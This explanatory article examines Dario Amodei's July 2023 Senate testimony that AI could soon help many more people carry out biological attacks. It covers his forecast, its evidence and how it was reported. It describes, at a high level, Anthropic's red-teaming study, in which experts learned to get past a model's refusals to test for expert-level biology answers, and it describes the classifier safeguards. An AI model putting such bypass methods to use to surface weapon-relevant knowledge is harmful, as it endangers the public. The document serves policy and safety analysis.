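# Dario Amodei's Senate testimony that AI could help people make biological weapons

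## When was the hearing, and what was it for?

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified before a subcommittee of the United States Senate. He said there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building in Washington. It began at 3:07 p.m., according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended, on a day when many senators were still flying back to the capital. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, presided, and Josh Hawley of Missouri attended as ranking member, the senior Republican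 on the panel. The other three were Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn.

Three witnesses testified under oath. Amodei, the only one who ran a company that sold AI models, spoke first. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of the Mila institute in Quebec, had helped develop deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent most of the previous decade studying how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

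### The date

The testimony took place in late July 2023, though some accounts wrongly place it in February 2026. The best-known wording, that AI could help "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors" develop biological weapons, comes from Diane Bartz's Reuters story *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Bartz wrote that AI companies had made promises to the White House "last week", and they made those promises on 21 July 2023. Republished copies of the story can mislead readers about the date. The copy at ThePrint, an Indian news site, has "Wednesday, December 10, 2025" at the top of the page, apparently the date someone visited the site rather than the publication date.

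The same subcommittee met on 10 February 2026, but on another subject. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Arctic Frost Accountability* (2026) lists three telephone company executives and two lawyers as witnesses. The Congressional Record's *Congressional Program Ahead* (2026) shows no Judiciary Committee hearing on AI in its schedules for 3 to 13 February. Reporters expected Amodei to hold private meetings that month. Rabello's *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday* (2026) describes a planned closed-door meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, and Birnbaum's *Anthropic CEO Amodei to Meet With Sen. Warren on Tuesday* (2026) describes a planned conversation with Senator Elizabeth Warren.

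### What the subcommittee wanted

Blumenthal said in his opening statement that he wanted to move from general principles to specific recommendations and to "write real laws, enforceable laws". The measures he suggested would require companies doing high-risk AI work to get a licence, and would have independent parties, or preferably a new government body, test and audit their systems. They would also limit some uses of AI in elections and in nuclear warfare, and require companies to label AI-generated material and open their data to researchers. Blumenthal wanted the new body to fund research into countermeasures as well as write rules and respond to breaches.

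Hawley said his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, but he wasn't sure the hearing would lead to anything. He complained that Congress had talked for years about regulating the large technology companies, with "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote in the Senate. Both men had social media in mind, and thought Congress had waited too long to act on it. A few weeks earlier they had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 shields social media companies from many lawsuits over what their users post. The bill would deny that shield to AI, so that people could sue AI companies.

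Biological weapons were one of many subjects at the hearing. Blumenthal first asked the witnesses about threats to the 2024 election. Other senators asked about scams that imitate a grandchild's voice, Spotify's song recommendations, chip factories in Taiwan and the wages of contractors in Kenya who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. Bartz's headline makes the hearing sound narrower than it was, although the misuse of biology was the only danger Amodei described in any detail in his short statement.

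### AI in the middle of 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, about eight months before the July hearing, and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Fortune (2023) recounted that an open letter then called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems, to give society time to consider the risks. Blumenthal said at the hearing that he did not expect a pause, and he compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

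Blumenthal's subcommittee had held an earlier AI hearing in the same room on 16 May; the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) contains the proceedings. Blumenthal opened that hearing with a software imitation of his voice, built from his Senate speeches, reading an introduction that ChatGPT had written. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the witnesses as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. O'Brien's Associated Press report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), led with Altman's statement to the senators that government intervention "will be critical" as AI systems grow more powerful. Montgomery asked for a lighter approach, which she called "precision regulation". Blumenthal said that by July, "scary" was the word he heard most often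 from people around the country.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that generates text. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that such a model tries to predict a likely response to a person's request, like the auto-complete function on a phone but on a much larger and more complex scale. To build one, a developer collects an enormous body of text and has the model repeatedly predict what comes next. After each round, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the next predictions are a little better. Russell told the July hearing that these systems have billions or trillions of parameters and that how they work inside remains a mystery.

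Engineers don't write knowledge of tax law or viruses into a model built this way. It acquires biology from its training text, as it does grammar, and the developer has to find out afterwards what it can do. One method is red teaming, which Amodei defined for the senators as "adversarial testing of AI systems to uncover bad behavior". He warned them that such testing was at an early stage, and that some bad behaviours were hard to detect until a company had released the model widely and the public was already exposed to them.

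### Anthropic and Claude 2

Anthropic was a young company that competed directly with OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees had founded it, as Silicon Republic noted, and Amodei was one of them. It is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that also commits to a stated public purpose. Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested 300 million dollars for a stake of at least 10 per cent. Amodei agreed that this was broadly correct and added that Google controlled no seats on the board.

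Anthropic had first offered its chatbot to a wide range of customers on 14 March 2023, as it announced in *Introducing Claude* (2023). Claude 2 followed on 11 July, two weeks before the hearing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety* (2023) reported that anyone in the United States or the United Kingdom could try it on a website, and that businesses could connect their own software to it. The White House counted it among the models at the industry's frontier, alongside GPT-4. "Frontier model" has since become the usual term for one of the most capable models at a given time.

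Amodei presented Claude 2 as a product that included many of Anthropic's safety improvements. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A company can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, and ban the accounts of people who misuse it. For the training, Anthropic developed a method it called constitutional AI. The developer writes a set of principles, the model's answers are repeatedly compared with them during training, and one copy of the model helps train another. Amodei told the senators more than once that the method was still imperfect.

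### The White House commitments

On Friday 21 July, four days before the hearing, President Biden hosted seven companies that had each agreed to voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), listed biosecurity among the most significant risks that the companies would test for before releasing a system, partly with the help of independent experts.

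The White House's full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. The first is internal and external red teaming. The companies promised "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, particularly to how AI might "lower barriers to entry" for people who want to develop or use weapons. Amodei described a similar danger to the Senate the following Tuesday, after the White House and his competitors had already taken up the idea.

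The remaining points cover a good deal of ground:

- sharing information about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to defeat safeguards
- protecting unreleased models from theft
- rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses
- marking audio and visual material that AI has generated
- publishing reports on what each major new model can and cannot do
- research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
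- building AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any that companies had already released, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. The promise of red teaming therefore did not cover the models people were using on the day of the hearing. Companies may well have tested those models anyway, as Anthropic did, but the agreement did not require it.

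The agreement also provided no penalty for a company that broke its commitments. Blumenthal praised the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", because on the most serious issues the companies had promised little more than to give attention to the problem. The administration hardly disagreed. It described the commitments as a first step, expected new laws to follow, and recorded that the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Russell wanted to go further immediately, and proposed that the government force companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

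Eight more companies signed on in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

### Open-weight models and uplift

The point about theft concerns a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Most of the companies' safeguards depend on the weights staying on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse, change filters or close accounts. Some developers instead publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter. Researchers and small firms benefit greatly from this, but the developer can no longer withdraw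 the model.

Bengio raised the matter in connection with elections. He said that training a large model from scratch might cost a hundred million dollars, but adapting a published one to a new task, such as flooding the internet with posts from an AI troll, is very cheap. Labelling rules would not help much against people who intended to ignore them. As an immediate remedy, he suggested no longer releasing large pretrained models in a form that others could adapt. He thought governments could still act because very few companies could make such models in 2023.

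Amodei's forecast also depends on uplift, the researchers' term for how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Red teaming can establish that a model will answer a dangerous question, and experts can judge whether the answer is correct, but the model has added very little if the same answer is in any textbook. The amount of uplift depends on who is asking. A trained virologist may learn nothing from an answer that would be new to a novice, a person without laboratory training in biology. Bartz's word "unskilled" suggests novices. Even a person who understands a correct answer may still fail at the lab work. To measure uplift, researchers therefore have to watch people attempt the same task with and without the model, and compare how far each group gets.

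## What exactly did Amodei say about biological weapons?

Amodei gave the subcommittee a six-page written statement and delivered a shorter version of it aloud. In both, he grouped the dangers of AI by how soon they might arrive. The short-term risks in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) were problems that AI systems already had or were about to have, such as bias, factual errors, loss of privacy and propaganda. The long-term risks would come from systems that act in the world on their own, and at the extreme they included a threat to humanity as a whole. He put biological weapons among the medium-term risks. Within two to three years, he wrote, AI might become so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse it "to cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology".

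He wanted the senators to concentrate on this middle group, which he said presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity". The short-term risks were in the news every day. The long-term ones seemed to him at least potentially real, but too abstract and distant for legislators to tackle directly, and he suggested that work on nearer dangers would be good practice for addressing them. The written statement also names cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology as fields open to misuse, but Amodei only suspected a problem in those, while his company had spent six months studying the problem in biology.

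### The argument, step by step

The argument itself takes up less than a page. In the spoken version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee printed in its record of the hearing, it runs as follows:

1. Some steps in producing a biological weapon take knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and a high level of specialised expertise.
2. The difficulty of getting that knowledge is one of the things that currently keep people safe from attacks.
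3. The AI tools of 2023 can fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably".
4. A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems that Anthropic expects in two to three years suggests a substantial risk that they will fill in all the missing pieces.
5. Many more actors could then carry out large-scale biological attacks.

Amodei based his account of what models could do in 2023 on a finding from Anthropic's study, but his claim about models in 2025 or 2026 was a forecast. It was a bold one because it concerned all of the steps in making a biological weapon, while the finding concerned only some. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post published the day after the hearing, explained that causing harm often means stringing together many pieces of accurate information.

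A model can do well on most parts of a long task and still be nearly useless for the whole, but a modest gain in reliability can change that quickly. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right in only about 11 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, that rises to about 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent, to about 90 per cent.

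The conclusion about attackers also assumes that a lack of knowledge is what has held them back. Amodei said only that it was "one of the things" holding them back. People who acquire the knowledge may still lack materials, laboratory skill or any wish to attack.

### The written and spoken versions

The most important difference between the written and spoken versions is that Amodei left a condition out of his forecast when he spoke. In writing, he said there was a substantial risk that AI would supply all of the missing knowledge "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

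The condition affects what the forecast means. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions doesn't erase what it has learned. Amodei made this point about a week later in an interview with the podcast host Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He said that with current methods the knowledge and abilities remain, and the model "is just taught not to output them". The written forecast therefore concerns what a person could get out of a model with weak safeguards or none. If every capable model had safeguards that worked, the forecast could be correct and the harm would still not occur. The spoken forecast, taken literally, applies whatever the companies do.

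Few people in the room probably took it so literally. Amodei immediately added that Anthropic had put protections into its own models and that the risk required "a systemic policy response", neither of which would make sense if the danger were unavoidable. Blumenthal had also read the prepared statements. But someone who sees only the spoken sentence, in a news story for instance, gets a starker claim than the one Amodei put in writing.

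Amodei was also more careful about the attackers in his written statement, where he wrote that AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" who are technically capable of a large attack. In his spoken testimony, he described AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", although many people who are capable of an attack would never attempt one. He did make one part of his reasoning clearer in speech, saying outright that the scarcity of expert knowledge helps keep people safe. Readers of the written statement have to infer this.

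Amodei doubted that guardrails would cover every developer with a capable model, as they would need to. He wrote that bad actors could build their own AI, steal one from a company's servers, or adapt an open-source model once powerful enough ones existed. He told the hearing that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited", but that he was worried about where such models were heading.

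Anthropic restored the condition in its blog post, writing that models might soon present risks to national security "if unmitigated". It expected this within two to three years "rather than five or more". An unprotected model, it wrote, could speed up work that a bad actor could have done with the internet alone, and could make possible some tasks that the person could not otherwise do. The company thought both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Amodei's spoken statement did not include these details, which give a better idea of how far the company thought the danger had come by July 2023.

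### The dates

Two to three years from the hearing means late July 2025 to late July 2026. Amodei was forecasting when AI models might be able to supply the missing knowledge, and he gave no date for an attack.

He repeated the figure several times that afternoon, with varying confidence. He told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", a stronger claim than saying there was a substantial risk. In an exchange with Hawley about computer chips, he compared the same two to three years with the five to seven he thought it would take to move chip factories to the United States.

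Amodei named calendar years only near the end of the hearing, after Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do immediately. Amodei asked for compulsory testing of AI models and said it had to happen fast. To focus people's minds on the biological risks, he said, he would "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". If nothing was in place to restrain what people could do with AI systems, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time". He had dropped a similar condition from his opening statement. By "target" he could have meant either when the danger would arrive or a deadline for Congress, but the difference is small, since he wanted the tests to be ready before the danger arrived. The years he named also extended his earlier period at both ends, because 2024 was only five months away and 2026 would end five months after the three years were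 up.

When Patel asked him to make the forecast more concrete, Amodei said the trend showed "every sign" of a real problem in two or three years. A few minutes later he was more guarded: "I wouldn't say it's 100%. It could be 50-50." This was the closest he came to giving a probability that summer. It would be a mistake to treat it as a calculation, but it does show he thought there was a good chance the danger would not appear in that time.

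### What the newspapers reported

The phrase "otherwise unskilled malevolent actors" is a summary by Bartz, the Reuters reporter. Amodei didn't use the word "unskilled" in his written statement or at the hearing. He spoke of "a much larger set of actors", which could include trained biologists who lack one particular speciality. The closest remark in the transcript came from Bengio, who said that as open models became more capable, bad actors would not need "very strong expertise" to take advantage of them. An experiment on complete beginners tests Bartz's version of the claim, and it could find no effect even if AI helped people with some training.

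Bartz also cut the quotations in ways that changed their meaning. Her story quotes Amodei as saying that AI tools "can fill in some of these steps" but leaves out the words that followed, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Another quotation, which begins "By enabling many more actors", joins the end of his forecast to the next sentence. It leaves out the forecast's timeframe of two to three years and the words "substantial risk", so the story presents the grave threat to national security without a date or any uncertainty.

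The same story also reported that AI was "not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon", and that Amodei called this a medium-term risk. Amodei had said that the models of 2023 could already help a little, with some of the steps and some of the time, which is not quite how the story put it. Still, the sentence made clear that he was talking mainly about the future, and people who repeat the line about unskilled actors should repeat this one too.

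Other news reports described the warning differently. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) said that "malign actors" could use AI to make biological weapons easier to produce, but did not suggest that they would be amateurs. Fox News's *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023) said that AI could be "just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for such attacks, which is close to the written statement. A report in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, gave the time as "as little as two years", the near end of Amodei's range. It later said he had "predicted" that malicious actors could use AI to help develop the weapons within two or three years, though he had described this as a risk, which he would soon put at perhaps even odds.

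### The growth figures

Amodei's written statement includes figures for how fast AI was advancing. He wrote that one could roughly measure the "power or intelligence" of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year.

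Amodei wrote that these rates compound to produce "a staggering rate of progress", but he didn't do the multiplication. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by the square root of 2, or about 1.41 times, each year. The rest follows:

| | Slow end of his range | Fast end of his range |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of chips, per year | 2 times | 5 times |
| Speed of chips, per year | 1.41 times | 2 times |
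| Efficiency of algorithms, per year | 2 times | 2 times |
| All three together, per year | about 5.7 times | 20 times |
| After two years | 32 times | 400 times |
| After three years | about 180 times | 8,000 times |

At the fast end of the range, a developer would need only about 21 months to achieve the growth that takes three years at the slow end. Extrapolating from these figures can support a forecast of "within a few years", but not a choice between 2025 and 2026.

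Later measurements fit the hardware part of the range. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. Amodei's figures for the quantity and speed of chips multiply to a factor of between 2.8 and 10 a year, so five is near the middle. If algorithms did double in efficiency every year, the total would grow by a factor of 10 a year, or 1,000 in three years. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in computing to longer training runs, which Amodei did not list. It also estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. That is similar to the pace Amodei gave for chip speed, although performance per dollar is a different quantity.

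In a second interview with Patel, in 2026, Amodei said the exponential growth of AI technology had gone "about as I expected", plus or minus "a year or two here and there". An error of that size is large for a forecast of two to three years, though it is small over a long trend.

### From computing to dangerous ability

These figures describe what developers put into a model. Amodei multiplied them together and called the result the system's power or intelligence, which wrongly suggested that a thousand times more computing makes a model a thousand times more able.

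More computing reliably lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word in a text. The improvement tends to follow a power law. In its simplest form, every tenfold increase in computing reduces the loss by the same proportion. If that proportion were 10 per cent, an 8,000-fold increase, which is nearly four tenfold increases, would cut the loss by about a third. No one can tell from the loss alone whether a cut of that size would make a great difference to what the model can do or very little.

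Amodei had helped to document the trend while at OpenAI. He told Patel that researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but that "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". He compared the difference to that between forecasting the average weather and forecasting the weather on a particular day. Models had learned arithmetic and programming at times nobody foresaw, sometimes very abruptly.

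Later research supports what he said. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language-model tasks from an earlier study to see how scores changed as the loss improved. Scores rose smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent. On others, larger models did worse, scores rose and then fell, or there was no trend. On some, the models made little progress and then improved suddenly.

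That result doesn't favour either side in an argument about biological weapons, because a dangerous ability might arrive years after the extrapolated date or follow a sudden improvement that earlier scores hadn't suggested. Lourie and colleagues also warned that their data came from only two research projects and that better methods might make more tasks predictable. The same group at New York University has since made some progress. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard type of curve.

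*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also gives Amodei's case some support. It reports that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". So better prediction and greater ability go together, and it would be odd if biology were an exception. But it is hard to know beforehand which abilities a given improvement will bring.

Amodei's argument therefore assumes that the abilities needed to fill in the missing steps improve as models grow, and fast enough to become reliable within three years. His growth figures can't establish this, but he did have some evidence for it. Anthropic reported "indications that the models are more capable as they get larger" in its biology tests, and Amodei told Patel that the forecast came from comparing the latest models with earlier ones. A trend in performance on the task itself is much better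 evidence than a trend in computing. It can also give some warning of a sudden jump. In arithmetic, he said, the probability that a model assigned to the right answer could climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model began to answer correctly.

But the company kept the details of its biology results private, so outsiders could not see how steep the trend was or how many models it covered. On public biology benchmarks, AI systems mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and have since clearly passed them on most tests, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Many of those benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, whereas Amodei was worried about knowledge that people can't look up.

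## What evidence did he have in 2023?

Amodei's main evidence was a six-month study of how far large language models could help someone misuse biology. In his written statement, he described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. A blog post Anthropic published the next day explained how the company did the study but included no table of results and did not name the testers.

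In November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm, to do the testing. In December, the firm's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, sent a statement to a Senate forum on AI. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023) gave several details that Anthropic had left out of its post.

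### How the testers worked

The experts and Anthropic's staff first worked out which information would be dangerous, how a person would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate a model's answers would have to be, and how often, before they mattered. The experts then spent more than 150 hours learning how to talk to the model and get past its refusals, and assessing its answers. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests, which it aimed to automate and repeat on later models.

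The experts used a secure connection to a version of the model without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools. That suited a forecast about weakly protected models, because a test of the public product would have measured its safeguards as well as the model. But the results don't show how much help an ordinary customer could have got from Claude in the summer of 2023, which may have been much less.

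Casagrande wrote that his team had drawn up several dozen questions about critical gaps in knowledge that a person making a biological weapon would have to fill. His staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology. The team asked each question at least ten times because a language model picks its words partly by chance, so its answers to the same question can vary in quality.

### What they found

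Anthropic reported that frontier models at the time could sometimes produce detailed, accurate and useful knowledge "at an expert level". This didn't happen often in most of the areas the experts studied, but it did in some, which the company did not name.

Casagrande's account sounds more alarming. He wrote that the models often made mistakes or invented answers, but answered almost all of the questions accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always. The two accounts are compatible, because "at least some of the time" is an easy standard to meet when the testers ask every question ten times. A model that gets a question right on only one try in five has about an 89 per cent chance of getting it right at least once in ten. An expert can pick out the good answers from the ten, but a novice might have no way to choose between conflicting answers. The words "incompletely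 and unreliably" in Amodei's testimony are therefore an important qualification.

Amodei's forecast depended even more on the trend than on what the models could already do. Anthropic's post mentioned only "indications" that larger models did better. Casagrande said his firm and the developers had run a separate test on versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the simulated earlier models did significantly worse. Repetition on that scale can reveal abilities that are only just appearing. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will almost always score zero in ten tries, but about ten in 10,000.

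That is the best public evidence for Amodei's claim that the danger was growing. But it covers at most about a year of progress, and Casagrande published no scores, so outsiders couldn't use it to work out when the models would become reliable. Like Amodei, he was estimating from a short trend, but his guess was more pessimistic. He wrote that if his team had done the study a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and that a year later "models that could truly aid misuse might already be available".

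Anthropic judged that the effects were "likely small today" but growing. This was the opinion of people who had seen the results, and the company had not measured the effects. It also expected models to become more capable in biology once they could use software tools.

### The safeguards that helped

Anthropic said that two kinds of safeguard had reduced the danger, and that it had already added both to its public model. For the first, it used constitutional AI to train the model to distinguish better between harmful and harmless uses of biology, and it reported that this "meaningfully" reduced harmful answers.

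The other was a set of filters based on classifiers, programs that in this case sort text into dangerous and acceptable. Anthropic said the filters made it harder for a person to collect the many pieces of expert-level information they would need. A filter that misses an occasional answer can still be useful against someone who needs a long series of them.

The company published no figures for either the new training or the filters, so readers can't tell how much these safeguards reduced harmful answers or how often they blocked legitimate biologists. Still, the finding gave Amodei some reason to think that guardrails could work, as his written forecast assumed, at least for companies willing to build them.

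### What the study could not show

Anthropic's post describes experts questioning the model and judging its answers, but no comparison group attempting the same tasks with only a search engine or a library. Without that comparison, the study couldn't measure uplift. Anthropic acknowledged the gap and listed a comparison with a search engine as "a very important experiment to repeatedly run". Casagrande wrote that the red teaming alone did not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a language model was the best place to get it. He said that as late as December 2023, nobody had done a large enough experiment to find out.

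Semafor's reporter also objected mainly to the lack of a comparison. She argued that there was not yet enough evidence that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism, "especially compared to using a traditional search engine", but she included Casagrande's reply that the models were "a lot more capable" in science than he had expected.

Amodei partly answered this complaint in his testimony. He told the senators that the models could fill in steps that people couldn't look up, which would mean they already offered something a search engine could not. But this relied on experts' judgment of what a search could find, which is easy to get wrong. Public information can be scattered over so many papers that it seems unavailable. A model that gathers it saves time, perhaps a great deal, but a patient person could have managed without it. Because Amodei didn't say what the steps were,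 people outside the study couldn't tell whether the information was truly unavailable or only scattered.

The study also examined only a model's answers. Researchers did not test whether people could act on them in a laboratory until later controlled trials.

### Keeping the details secret

Anthropic withheld the details of its findings, calling them "highly sensitive". There is a strong case for doing so, because a full report would have contained the experts' questions, the correct answers and a list of the subjects on which the models were most reliable, all of which would be useful to the people the company was worried about. Publication also can't be undone. Bengio took a similar view of research on defending against dangerous AI. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he thought some of it should be "classified and not shared with anyone, only trusted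 parties".

The secrecy was a problem because Amodei was asking Congress to legislate based partly on results that independent scientists couldn't examine. They couldn't check whether the questions were good or whether other experts would have marked the answers the same way. When Semafor asked about the findings in November, Anthropic declined to say more.

Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". Their reaction is some evidence, but it is weaker than a review, because people at a briefing usually hear the results from those who produced them. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described one such meeting, at which Casagrande briefed White House officials on AI and biological risk. The Star's *AI bots told scientists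 how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported that a similar White House demonstration took place in 2023 and that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had helped to prepare it.

Anthropic could probably have published more without helping anyone do harm. Casagrande's statement gave the approximate number of questions, the number of repetitions and the direction of the trend without disclosing any of the questions. Anthropic could also have given the share of questions that each model answered correctly. It proposed setting up new, impartial organisations that could handle sensitive information and run national security tests for companies and governments. Meanwhile, it was trying out a process for telling other AI companies about the risks it found and the remedies. Amodei said at the hearing that much of this was voluntary and that "a lot of legal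 and process infrastructure" was missing.

### Experts or graduate students?

When outsiders can't check a test's results, it matters a great deal who ran the test. Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal recalled a private conversation in which Amodei had told him about the "world-class biosecurity experts" who tested Claude 2. He thought Amodei might also have mentioned another company that "basically used graduate students to do the same task". Blumenthal saw "an enormous difference" between the two, noted that no law required either, and asked whether Congress should set qualifications for testers.

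Amodei said that he was "spiritually" very much in agreement, but he wouldn't criticise any particular company, and the company that used students isn't named in the U.S. Senate record. He called the contrast an object lesson in how a company can run a test in good faith, believe it is reliable and later find out that it wasn't. In biology, he said, the key had been to have world experts and to "zero in on a few things", while in other fields it might be something else. He endorsed a very high level of expertise, but thought it mattered more that the rules could change as people learned which tests worked. He compared the situation to the first years of flight, when nobody knew how to tell whether a machine would crash.

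Blumenthal took the exchange as proof that voluntary, unspecific commitments were not enough, since companies under economic pressure can cut corners. In the White House commitments of the previous Friday, companies had promised red teaming, and a company could have used either kind of tester and claimed to have kept that promise.

Blumenthal was surely right to prefer experts for finding out what a model knows. A tester with less expertise may not think of the difficult questions, and may be fooled by a wrong answer that sounds right. But experts are poor stand-ins for the people in Amodei's forecast. They know what to ask and can discard the mistakes, so they may get more out of a model than a novice could. Graduate students would be closer to the "much larger set of actors" that worried him. The best test would probably have less experienced people attempt the task and experts mark their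 work.

### What others had reported by July 2023

Amodei's written statement cites Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, who had already raised the subject with the Senate homeland security committee on 8 March. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) listed "the design of advanced biological weapons" among the grave challenges for which the United States was unprepared. He also recommended more spending on biosecurity, because people might use AI to design pathogens much more destructive than those in nature. In April he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that new cyber weapons and bioweapons were what kept him up at night (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

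Matheny had held senior posts in the White House and in intelligence research, so his judgement deserved attention, but he cited no experiment. He was concerned that AI could make the weapons themselves more harmful, while Amodei was mainly worried that it would help more people make them. Amodei cited him only for "some similar concerns", which is about as much as Matheny's March testimony can support.

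That same month, OpenAI had published the results of something closer to a test in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for many kinds of danger, and some of them looked at nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, a comparison Anthropic had not yet made. Research with GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI thought the information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training.

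The GPT-4 System Card also concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough on its own for anyone to develop a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. Many answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. Amodei described much the same pattern to the senators in July, and his account is more credible because OpenAI's findings came from a competitor's model and a separate group of testers. The findings were only a rough measurement, because the testers picked their own questions and OpenAI did not publish how many there were or separate the results for biology from those for other weapons. The System Card attributed the danger largely to information that was public but hard to find, so its evidence that GPT-4 could save research time doesn't confirm Amodei's stronger claim about knowledge that people couldn't find on Google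 at all.

In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an MIT classroom exercise that attracted attention because it involved people with no background in biology. Students who were not scientists, together with instructors, split into three groups of three or four and had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Esvelt, one of the paper's authors, conceived the exercise. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pathogens that could cause a pandemic widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

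That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from an hour of questions in a classroom, though the exercise was a good reason to run a proper experiment. Nobody did any laboratory work. The students could also use search engines and had heard experts lecture on biological risk beforehand, so the exercise couldn't isolate what the chatbots had added. Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called it a qualitative exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", with no detailed records, and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They published because they found the results worrying and judged the risk of publishing tolerable.

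Another paper from June 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, left open whether the language models of the time were better than search engines at teaching people about biology that could be used for harm. Researchers have since tried to measure the difference, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models substantially improved novices' performance on biology tasks done at a computer.

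## How did the senators and the other witnesses respond?

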